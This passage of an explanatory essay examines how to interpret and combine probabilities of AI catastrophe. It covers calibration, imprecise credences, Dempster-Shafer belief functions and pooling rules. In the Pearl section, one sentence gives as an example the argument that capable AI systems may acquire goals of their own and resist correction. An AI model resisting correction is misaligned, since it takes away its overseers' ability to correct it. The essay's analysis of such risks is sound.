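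Calibration also links probabilities to frequencies, and it doesn't require the events to be alike. The claims to which someone gives 30% can be one-off and unrelated, such as that a coalition will fall, a drug trial will succeed or a volcano will erupt, as long as there are enough of them to check whether about 30% come true.

Dawid shows that this kind of check becomes stricter when applied to subsets of the forecasts. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, a forecaster who always says 50% passes the ordinary test of calibration but fails on the odd-numbered days alone. The checker can choose other subsets, such as Tuesdays after two wet days, provided he uses only information the forecaster also had. A coherent forecaster who updates on the results as they come in must be certain that she will pass every such test in the long run, so failing one discredits her by her own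 standards.

Dawid adds that if two forecasters with the same information both pass all the tests, their probabilities must eventually converge. This is the closest the view comes to objectivity. But the result holds only for an endless series of forecasts, and a forecaster could change a finite number of them and still pass every test. No method can guarantee passing, either. So the result gives good reason to respect a forecaster with a long record, but it doesn't determine the right probability for any one event.

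Forecasts about AI are also weak test material because many of those a person makes on the same day will depend on the same few facts, such as whether progress continues at its present speed. Nearly all of them may then come true or fail together, so a hundred forecasts will reveal little more than a handful would.

### Whether finer numbers are more accurate

If credences are only feelings, 60% and 70% may describe the same feeling. US intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers for this reason, though the words have sometimes been misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

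*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which tells this story, tested whether the numbers contain more information than the words. The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The questions were about one-off events, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into a few bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. With three bins, for "low", "medium" and "high", a forecast of 70% becomes 83%. The average increases in error were as follows.

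| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The huge figures for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors were. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% has a Brier score of 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625. The median losses were smaller, at 54.7% for three bins and 141.7% for two. Every group lost accuracy when the researchers rounded its forecasts to two or three bins, so the finer distinctions carried information. Forecasters with an hour of training in probability were better at making such distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference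 once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy when the researchers rounded their probabilities to the seven official phrases. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. The researchers chose a cautious test, so the true number of levels is probably higher.

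The results at the ends of the scale matter most for AI, since many estimates of the probability of extinction are below 14%. For forecasts under 14% or over 86%, rounding to seven equal bins worsened superforecasters' accuracy scores by an average of 86%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median score slightly under the Brier rule and by 7.5% under the logarithmic rule. When ordinary people say 1%, their forecasts therefore seem to be no more informative, as a group, than if they had all said 7%. The average forecast in the study looked only 76 days ahead. Friedman and colleagues found similar results at the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but none of their forecasts ran for several years, let alone to 2100.

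### Alexander's defence of the numbers

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended probabilities for hard-to-model events in a 2024 essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He begins by pointing out that nobody objects when an expert says a Mars landing before 2050 is unlikely. Reaching Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but listeners may want to know how the chances differ. The expert can keep inventing phrases such as "extraordinarily unlikely" or use percentages, which serve as about a hundred such phrases in an order that everyone understands.

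Alexander also argues from the usefulness of the numbers. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might give 17% to a president being impeached. If events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and an oil trader who relies on the number does better than one who doesn't, he sees no reason not to call it the chance of impeachment. He says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

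This seems right about impeachment, but Alexander then gives his own shmrobability of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. A track record on similar questions gave the trader good reason to trust the 17%. No such record exists for 2100, so trust in the 20% has to rest on shorter-range forecasts, and people dispute how far those can support it.

Alexander says that probabilities are the result of reasoning, in reply to people who complain that they replace it. Mentioning that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% probability to a global catastrophe from AI is like mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. The listener learns that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, and where to look for them, though the number isn't itself an argument. This answers part of Masrani's complaint. It also means that the number is no better than the arguments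 behind it, so someone who has read them and found a mistake doesn't have to defer.

Alexander isn't troubled by the complaint that "50%" can mean either equal odds or ignorance. In his view, 50% is the right probability of heads for a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unknown process with two outcomes that someone has labelled "heads" and "tails". The difference in knowledge affects how much a person should change her estimate when she gets new evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone who is sure that the first coin is fair should stay at 50%, while someone who started out regarding every bias of the second coin as equally likely should move to 11/12, or about 92%. A single probability for an AI outcome doesn't show how much knowledge is behind it, so it helps to ask the speaker what would change her mind and by how much.

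### Coherent but far apart

The view's most serious weakness is that it allows very different credences in the same claim. A person who assigns 0.1% to AI catastrophe and 99.9% to its absence is as coherent as one who assigns 50% to each. Neither is open to a sure loss, and neither could be certain of doing better with other credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that strict subjectivists even permit a probability of 1 for the claim that "this sentence" rules the universe.

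Subjectivists usually reply that evidence will bring people's beliefs closer together. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* points out that two people who start far apart but follow the rules will tend to converge as evidence accumulates. They update their beliefs using Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. For each piece of evidence, a person multiplies her odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

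Suppose that a new AI system fails a safety test, and that both people think such a failure is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The pessimist's odds rise from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, or 91%. The optimist's rise from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, or about 1%. The same evidence has left them further apart in percentage points than before. For the optimist to reach 99.9%, close to the pessimist, the evidence would have to be a million times more likely if catastrophe is coming. A few hundred tosses can provide evidence that strong about a coin, but there is no such run of trials for AI, and the two may not even agree on the figure of ten. Most of what they believe now therefore comes from their *priors*, the beliefs they started with.

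Other replies add rules about which priors are reasonable. Ramsey proposed judging the habit behind a belief. If someone concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever it is yellow, her best credence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. One could apply the same test to the habits behind a p(doom), such as expecting trouble whenever a technology's inventors fear it. But someone has to decide which technologies count, which raises the reference class problem again.

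Another common rule is to defer to experts. If a person regards a forecaster as an expert on rain and learns only that the forecaster gives a 10% chance of it, her own probability should be 10% too. The rule works well for rain because the forecaster has been right before. Objective Bayesians go furthest. They hold that the evidence largely determines what a rational person believes, and the extreme version of their view holds that it determines a single number. Yet none of them has a method for producing that number for AI. In practice, the rules can exclude a credence formed by ignoring known facts, but they allow a wide range of others.

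### Fifty per cent if you know nothing

The principle of indifference, an old proposal that Keynes named but criticized, would give everyone the same starting point. Under this principle, a person with no reason to expect one possibility more than another should give them equal probabilities. Alexander relies on something like this when he writes that anyone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%.

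Giving every outcome an equal probability yields different answers depending on how the outcomes are divided. With two outcomes, "benign" and "not benign", each gets a half. If we split "not benign" into extinction and permanent disempowerment, "benign" falls to a third. With the five outcomes in AI Impacts' survey, "extremely bad" gets 20%. The person's probabilities change even though she has learned nothing about AI. Rewording can even make her probabilities incoherent. If she gives 50% to AI being the first thing to wipe out humanity, and 50% each to an engineered plague and an asteroid, her probabilities for three mutually exclusive events add up to 150%.

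Choosing the finest division doesn't solve the problem, because some quantities have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Someone who knows nothing more might say that half of them have sides shorter than six inches. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to one square foot, and a cube with six-inch sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so the answer could just as well be a quarter. Going by volume, it would be an eighth. Forecasts of AI have the same ambiguity. Someone who treats all arrival dates in a century as equally likely will disagree with someone who treats all speeds of progress as equally likely, because doubling the speed halves the time.

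Defenders of the principle reply that it works when the problem has a natural symmetry, as with a prize behind one of three doors. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to extend it by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same answer, which sometimes leaves only one solution. Nobody has found a symmetry of this kind in questions about the future of AI.

Alexander's better reply is that nobody has zero knowledge. People know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, so they should start from a low probability. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they can't simply count technologies. This reply is sensible, but it abandons the 50% figure. It depends instead on a judgement about how much AI resembles a harmless technology, which the principle of indifference can't supply.

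### Bets that nobody can collect

If credence is a betting price, it is hard to see what a credence in extinction could be. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to a buyer who expects extinction, because there will be nobody to pay her and nothing to buy. A seller would sell it for a cent even if she thought extinction nearly certain. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, someone in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, but it would be rash to infer his credence from that bet.

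If we define credence by the price a person regards as fair for a bet, no actual bet is needed, but the person must still imagine a prize in a world with no people left. Ramsey's method works better because nobody has to survive a bad outcome to collect anything. The person who was indifferent between building advanced AI and doing without it showed a credence of 0.75 in "benign". Voters, regulators and companies face real choices of that kind.

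Bets are hard to interpret here because a person can be cautious about AI either because she thinks disaster is likely or because she thinks it would be extraordinarily bad. To separate the two, she has to say how she would feel about a coin toss that could end in catastrophe, and few people have a steady answer to that. The accuracy argument avoids the problem because an opinion can be close to the truth whether or not anyone profits from it. Betting is perhaps best seen as a way of measuring credences that works well for elections but badly for the end of the world.

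### What one person's probability can mean

Dawid's paper is about the "individual risk" that doctors and courts assign to people. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traced the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for people with mutations in either of two genes. Jolie had taken a figure for a group as her own risk, whereas von Mises refused to apply a group's death rate to Mr. X.

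He doubts that there is a further fact that would make such figures correct. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, and 40% of all students fail statistics. Someone who knows only the first figure can reasonably put his risk of failing statistics at 10%, and someone who knows only the second can put it at 40%. Someone who knows both should combine them, but it is far from obvious how, and a third fact might change the answer again. Medicine has many such cases. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid methods of prediction can give the same patient very different risks when they use different risk factors.

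Dawid holds a moderate form of the belief view. If he had to assess whether a prisoner up for parole would commit a violent act, he would consider everything he knew about the man and about others like and unlike him, then name the odds at which he would bet. He thinks other people should care about his number only if his earlier forecasts had matched what happened. In a footnote, he writes that "there are no such things" as objective risks, so he should not be judged on how close he came to the man's.

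On this view, an expert who says 12% and a superforecaster who says 2% need not be estimating a single true risk. Each figure depends on what the forecaster knows and how she weighs it, and it makes sense even if the future is already determined, as long as nobody can see the causes. One of the two may still be far better informed. For parole, Dawid would consider using only a few simple facts about each prisoner, because forecasts that use fewer facts are cruder but easier to check against the outcomes of many cases. Using fewer facts wouldn't make forecasts about advanced AI easier to check, because there are no past cases to check them against.

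## The view that one number says too much

Someone who knows that Karl fails 10% of his exams, and that 40% of all students fail statistics, might put Karl's risk of failing statistics between 10% and 40% and decline to be more exact. An imprecise probability is a range like this, or a set of probabilities, in place of a single number. People who favour imprecise probabilities mostly agree with de Finetti that probability measures belief, but they reject his demand for one price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. Someone with little evidence about advanced AI might pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the AI is benign, sell the same ticket for 80 cents or more, and do nothing at the prices in between.

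### Weight and balance

Alexander gave 50% to heads both for a fair coin and for a coin of unknown bias. James Joyce, the philosopher who gave the accuracy argument, thinks a person's credences should differ between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains his distinction between the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, and its weight, meaning how much of it there is. If half of a hundred tosses have come up heads, the evidence is balanced and there is plenty of it. If nobody has tossed the coin, the evidence is balanced only because there is none. Joyce would give heads exactly 0.5 in the first case and the whole range from 0 to 1 in the second. He argues that even a perfect reasoner should have a range, because it is "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

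Alexander answered that the difference shows up later, in how much a person changes her estimate after seeing new tosses. That is true, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin now. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows the problem more clearly. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Someone who gives red a probability of 1/3 and blue a range from 0 to 2/3, and who dislikes unknown odds, can make both choices without contradicting herself, though she may still be unreasonable.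 Some economists think people are applying a habit that works well elsewhere, of suspecting that whoever offers a bet can rig it.

Ordinary arithmetic can also produce a range. Suppose a person gives a 60% probability to advanced AI arriving by 2060 and 70% to nobody having a reliable way to control it by then, but doesn't know how the two are connected. The probability that both happen is at most 60% and at least 30%, because 60% and 70% add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 points. Multiplying them gives 42%, but that is the right answer only if the two are independent, and she has no evidence that they are.

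In Joyce's version of the theory, a person's state of belief is a set of credence functions, each of which assigns an exact probability to every claim. He compares it to a committee whose members all have definite opinions that fit the evidence, a comparison he credits to Adam Elga, a leading critic of the view. The person believes whatever the members agree on. If their probabilities for benign AI range from 10% to 80%, she has no opinion on whether it is more likely than not. But she is sure that the probabilities of "benign" and "not benign" add up to 1, because they do for every member. This could not be inferred from the two ranges alone, 10% to 80% and 20% to 90%.

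When evidence comes in, each member updates by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a safety test goes well, and everyone thinks this is ten times as likely if AI will be benign as if it won't. The lowest member's probability rises from 10% (odds of 1:9) to 53% (10:9), and the highest member's from 80% (4:1) to 98% (40:1). The committee now agrees that benign AI is more likely than not.

If a committee covers the whole range from 0 to 1, evidence never narrows that range, because for any result and any number, some member will hold that number after updating. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce's range for the untossed coin has this problem. If the person's committee included members who refused to learn from earlier tosses, she would still have no view about the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. One reply is that nobody should start from total ignorance. But then she has to exclude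 some opinions at the start, and if she can't say why her credence should be 45% and not 46%, she probably can't say why her range should stop at 80% and not 81%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that all such theories are models, and a model should be only as complicated as the job requires. That seems fair, though someone could use the same answer to defend a single number.

### Two bets that pay for certain

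Elga's objection concerns how a person with a range of credences should act. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), he imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, so suppose a person's range is 0.1 to 0.8. Someone then tells her he will offer her two bets, one right after the other.

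- **Bet A** loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't.

If p is the credence in toothpaste, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars for Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars for Bet B.

| Credence in toothpaste | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 0.45 | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
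| 0.8 | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

The committee is split on both Bet A and Bet B, so she may refuse both. If she does, she gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have earned her $5 whatever came out of the bag. A person with a single credence can't make this mistake, because she refuses Bet A only if her credence is at least 0.6 and Bet B only if it is at most 0.4.

Elga then looks for a rule that would stop her from refusing both bets. She could bet by the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste would be worth $45 to her, and she might as well have had a credence of 45%. She could narrow her range to fit her choices, so that refusing Bet A makes her at least 60% confident of toothpaste. By that rule, though, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat. Or she could resolve to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A.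 Elga objects that when she is offered Bet B, she stands to win or lose the same sums as someone who was never offered Bet A. If she cares only about money, he sees no reason why different rules of rationality should apply to the two of them.

Elga wrongly listed one rule among those that let her refuse both bets. Under this rule, she chooses the option with the highest expected gain according to the committee member who is gloomiest about that option. If she accepts Bet A, she will add Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while the member gloomiest about Bet A values it alone at −$5. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, because the member gloomiest about Bet B values it at −$7.50. She foresees these choices when offered Bet A, so she compares $5 with nothing and accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), he conceded that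 this rule escapes his argument. He also identified a drawback, which is that the rule sometimes makes a person pay to avoid relevant information.

An adaptation of a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how that happens. Suppose an oracle knows whether advanced AI will be benign. She writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, paints over the original markings, and tosses it. Before looking, everyone on the committee gives heads 50%. If the coin shows "benign", it landed heads if and only if AI will be benign, so a member whose range for benign AI was 10% to 80% must now give heads 10% to 80%. If it shows "not benign", her range for heads becomes 20% to 90%. Either way, looking at the coin makes her estimate of how it landed much vaguer. This widening is called dilation.

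Suppose she is then offered a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before she looks, every member values it at $1. After she looks, the gloomiest member values it at −$7.80 or −$5.60, depending on what the coin shows. If she goes by the gloomiest member, she will refuse the bet after looking, so she should pay up to $1 not to look. With a single credence, free information never has a negative expected value. Defenders of ranges reply that no member of the committee has reasoned badly, since what the coin shows does bear on heads for anyone with a definite opinion about AI. I don't think this makes it less odd to pay to avoid free information, but it does explain where the oddity comes from.

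Other defenders deny that refusing both bets is irrational. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a person may go by one member's opinion for one bet and by another's for the next. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of choices, since she is free to take both bets. They also note that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

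A person who knows that both bets are coming can also consider them as a pair, which every member of the committee values at $5. Elga's argument is therefore strongest against someone who insists on judging each bet separately. Even if he is right that a perfectly rational person has exact credences, his argument doesn't help anyone choose between 10% and 80%, because he explicitly allows that the evidence may permit more than one exact credence.

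For forecasting, the more practical problem is how to score a range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an earlier theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. That is, no single numerical score always gives a forecaster a positive reason to report her true range rather than another. They conclude that Joyce can't keep both his accuracy argument and his ranges. Researchers have proposed weaker standards, but a tournament that accepted ranges would lose the incentive for honesty that the Brier score provides.

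Single numbers can also be unreliable. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews the "false confidence theorem", which concerns methods that start without prior information and turn data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity. Whatever level of probability one counts as confidence, there are false claims to which such a method will usually assign at least that much. For example, if the data are poor and the true value lies in a narrow band, the method will spread its probability widely and assign a high probability to the value lying outside the band. Martin proposes dropping the demand for single probabilities. The theorem requires a statistical model and data that one could in principle collect again, so it doesn't apply directly to benign AI, but it does undercut the idea that an exact distribution is always the safe way to express ignorance.

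### Belief and plausibility

A different approach keeps exact numbers but uses more of them. Dempster-Shafer theory, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, measures the support for a claim separately from the support against it, and lets the two add up to less than 1. Engineers have taken an interest in it for risks they can't measure precisely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes using it for AI. This is the CSET brief with the die that has one star, two blanks and three sides the player hasn't seen.

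The player knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. A player who wants a probability might estimate 1/3 from the three visible sides. Lohn writes the state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1: support for, support against, and ignorance. For the die, they are (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief is the first number, and plausibility is 1 minus the second.

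Suppose Mrs. Peacock, a witness with an 80% chance of being reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he is guilty, but if she isn't, her testimony is not evidence either way. The belief in his guilt is therefore 0.8, but the belief in his innocence is 0, not 0.2.

For AI, Lohn uses two groups from a Forecasting Research Institute study, whose probabilities for an existential catastrophe from AI were 0.1% and 25%. Written as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the second group's 25% might stand for (0.25, 0.75, 0), a firm opinion based on a lot of evidence, mostly against. It might also stand for (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), an opinion based on almost no evidence. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, and a minister would presumably want to know which one the group meant. Lohn adds that the two groups could have the same belief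 in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

### Two experts, five answers

Lohn's main example has two invented experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they count against catastrophe, the triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0), and the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

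| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree in the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells are contradictions and add up to a conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Catastrophe gets 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and no catastrophe gets 0.958. Since nothing remains for ignorance, belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule, named after the computer scientist Ronald Yager, counts the conflict as ignorance. The triplet is then (0.03, 0.68, 0.29), with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

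Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. If each expert has found separate reasons to think catastrophe unlikely, the two sets of reasons together are stronger than one. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure when the starting odds are even. But real AI experts have mostly read the same papers, and for that case Lohn recommends a form of averaging, an ordinary method of pooling.

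The analyst might instead treat the remainder as ignorance. Or the analyst might decide that the experts are only 30% reliable, multiply their numbers by 0.3 and treat the rest as ignorance. The results are as follows.

| Reading of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Support against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
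| Support against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Support against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Support against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The belief in catastrophe varies by a factor of ten, even though the experts' estimates stay at 15% and 20%. Much of this variation comes from the analyst's guess about what the experts meant, which is a reason to ask them. The rest comes from the choice of rule, which their answers won't settle. Lohn calls these varied results "an important shortcoming".

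### Zadeh's patient and Pearl's criticism

The best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who discussed Dempster-Shafer theory in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence and Its Implication* (1986). *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistical software package, gives the numbers. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and puts 1% on a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also puts 1% on a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their figures for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales what is left, dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

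The same could happen with AI. If one expert is 99% sure of a benign outcome and another is 99% sure of extinction, and each gives the last 1% to permanent disempowerment, the rule makes disempowerment certain.

This result comes largely from the zeros. Each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis, and if both are right to do so, only the tumour is left. Had each given the other's diagnosis a tenth of a percent, at the expense of their own, the tumour would have come out at about 5%. Yager's rule handles the original numbers better, because it assigns 0.9999 to ignorance and only 0.0001 to the tumour. The *Zadeh Example* guide defends Dempster's rule by remodelling the case, which has the same effect as assuming that at least one of the doctors is right. This gives 98% to "meningitis or concussion", a sensible conclusion. But the analyst reached it by noticing that the first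 answer was absurd, and nobody knows the right answer about AI well enough to notice such an error. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, think the rule itself is at fault, because it can't manage conflict and can give one source "dictatorial power".

Judea Pearl's criticism goes beyond the combination rule. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), he found that the theory has trouble with incomplete knowledge, especially when it is expressed in "if... then" sentences. The usual ways of writing such sentences in the theory lead to nonsensical conclusions when one chains them together or reasons case by case. This matters for AI because many arguments for catastrophe are chains of such sentences, for example that if companies build very capable systems, some will have goals of their own, and if they do, they will resist correction. In a *Rejoinder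 to Comments* on the article, Pearl called for extensive experiments and theoretical work before anyone could apply the method safely.

Pearl (1999) later told a mailing list that he had come to accept the theory by reading belief as a "probability of necessity" or of provability. This fits the examples well. In one roll out of six, what the player has seen guarantees a star, and there is an 80% chance that Mrs. Peacock's testimony proves the colonel guilty. But belief in this sense differs from what most people ask about AI. The probability that present evidence proves a catastrophe is coming may be close to zero, even if a catastrophe is quite likely.

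### From support to probability

Lohn connects the two kinds of question with a formula in a footnote. If C is the support for catastrophe and N the support against it, then

p = C/(C + N).

For the die, this correctly gives (1/6)/(1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3. But someone with a slight reason to expect catastrophe, no reason to expect the opposite, and a great deal of ignorance might have the triplet (0.01, 0, 0.99). The formula gives her a probability of 0.01/0.01 = 1, which would make her certain of a catastrophe she knows almost nothing about. The same happens with Lohn's first reading of his two experts, where (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.20, 0, 0.80) both become 100%. For complete ignorance, (0, 0, 1), the formula gives zero divided by zero.

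The formula leaves ignorance out of the calculation, so it treats the available evidence as a fair sample of the missing evidence. That is reasonable for a die if the player saw three sides at random, but not for AI, where people may have looked harder for reasons on one side. The footnote also describes ignorance as equivalent to a starting probability of 0.5, but splitting the ignorance equally between the two sides would give 5/12 instead of 1/3 for the die, and 50.5% for the triplet (0.01, 0, 0.99).

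The choice affects Lohn's claim about the two groups. He gives them the triplets (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), which share a belief of 0.0005 but yield probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. If we split the ignorance equally, the same triplets yield 25% and 50%, and the disagreement shrinks from a factor of 250 to a factor of two. So the example illustrates the formula but provides little evidence about the people in the two groups.

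Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Experts can answer in words, so this advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic for combining triplets. Lohn admits that their answers may be no more accurate than their probabilities, since both are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". Still, an expert who says "10%, and I have almost nothing to go on either way" tells a minister more than one who says only "10%".

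### Outcomes that nobody has listed

The player with the half-seen die at least knows that it has six sides. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that with advanced AI people can't even list the possible outcomes. They contrast this with Knight's uncertainty, which they take to be the case where one can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. When a company tests a new drug, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how serious it can be. AI, by contrast, might cause harms that nobody has thought of.

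This is a particular problem for insurers. Their simplest model adds up the losses from each event over a period, so they need to know how often events happen and how the size of the losses varies. They can't estimate how losses vary without some idea of what the events are. People also tend to imagine that future disasters will resemble past ones.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They want one team to write detailed scenarios, moving events from the third group into the second, and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each scenario. The teams would then repeat the exercise, each learning from the other's results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The US Treasury has asked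 them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west.

In the researchers' mathematical model, this process gives better estimates than looking only at past events, if certain assumptions about its costs hold. They also expect it to restrain panic, since a frightening story may look less likely once someone has to spell out each step. But it could have the opposite effect, because each added detail can make a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less probable. This is a good reason to keep the underwriters separate from the writers. The underwriters' figures for events that have never happened are still credences, and there is no series of similar cases to correct them.

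A person can have a credence in benign AI without a full list of outcomes, because "benign" and "not benign" cover everything, including what nobody has imagined, and her two credences can add up to 1. But the outcomes she hasn't thought of make those numbers hard to justify. If she reaches 10% for "not benign" by adding up the scenarios she knows of, she has given zero probability to all the others. If she adds something for the others, she has nothing to base it on except perhaps how often people in the past have failed to see what was coming. Updating is hard too, because to use Bayes' theorem she must estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if the truth were something she hasn't thought of.

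Philosophers call this condition unawareness, and some conclude from it that an altruist who wants to improve the whole future has, in the words of a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another". They argue that she is unaware of most of what her actions might lead to, so she has to use a wide range of probabilities. For any action, some probabilities in that range would imply that it does more good than harm, and others that it does not. The post, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses this argument because it depends on ranges, which Elga's paper argues against.

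That is too hasty, because Elga has conceded that his two-bet argument doesn't refute at least one rule for acting on ranges, and an exact credence in something one has never thought of is as hard to justify as a range. The drastic conclusion also doesn't follow from unawareness alone. It requires the further assumption that a person may prefer an action only when every probability in her range favors it. Someone who instead judges each action by its lowest expected value across the range can usually rank her options, even when the range is very wide.

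## How several probabilities are combined into one

Setting a budget or comparing AI with other dangers usually requires one probability, but asking several experts produces several. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. Suppose three experts put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Depending on which of four common rules is used, the combined probability is 18.4%, 5%, 3.6% or 0.14%.

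### Four rules

Let the experts' probabilities be p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and their odds o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, where o = p/(1 − p). Each expert has a weight w, and the weights add to 1. For now, each of the three experts here has a weight of 1/3, whether or not some deserve more.

- **The average**, or linear pool, is P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. The three experts' average is (0.1% + 5% + 50%)/3 = 18.4%.
- **The median** is the middle answer, here 5%. With an even number of experts, it is usually the midpoint of the two middle answers.
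- **The geometric mean of odds** is O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, which converts back to a probability as P = O/(1 + O). The experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0526 and 1. Their product is 0.0000527, and the cube root of that is 0.0375, or 3.6%. Taking this mean is the same as averaging the log odds, so statisticians call it logarithmic pooling.
- **Extremizing** means raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. With a = 2, the odds of 0.0375 become 0.0014, or 0.14%.

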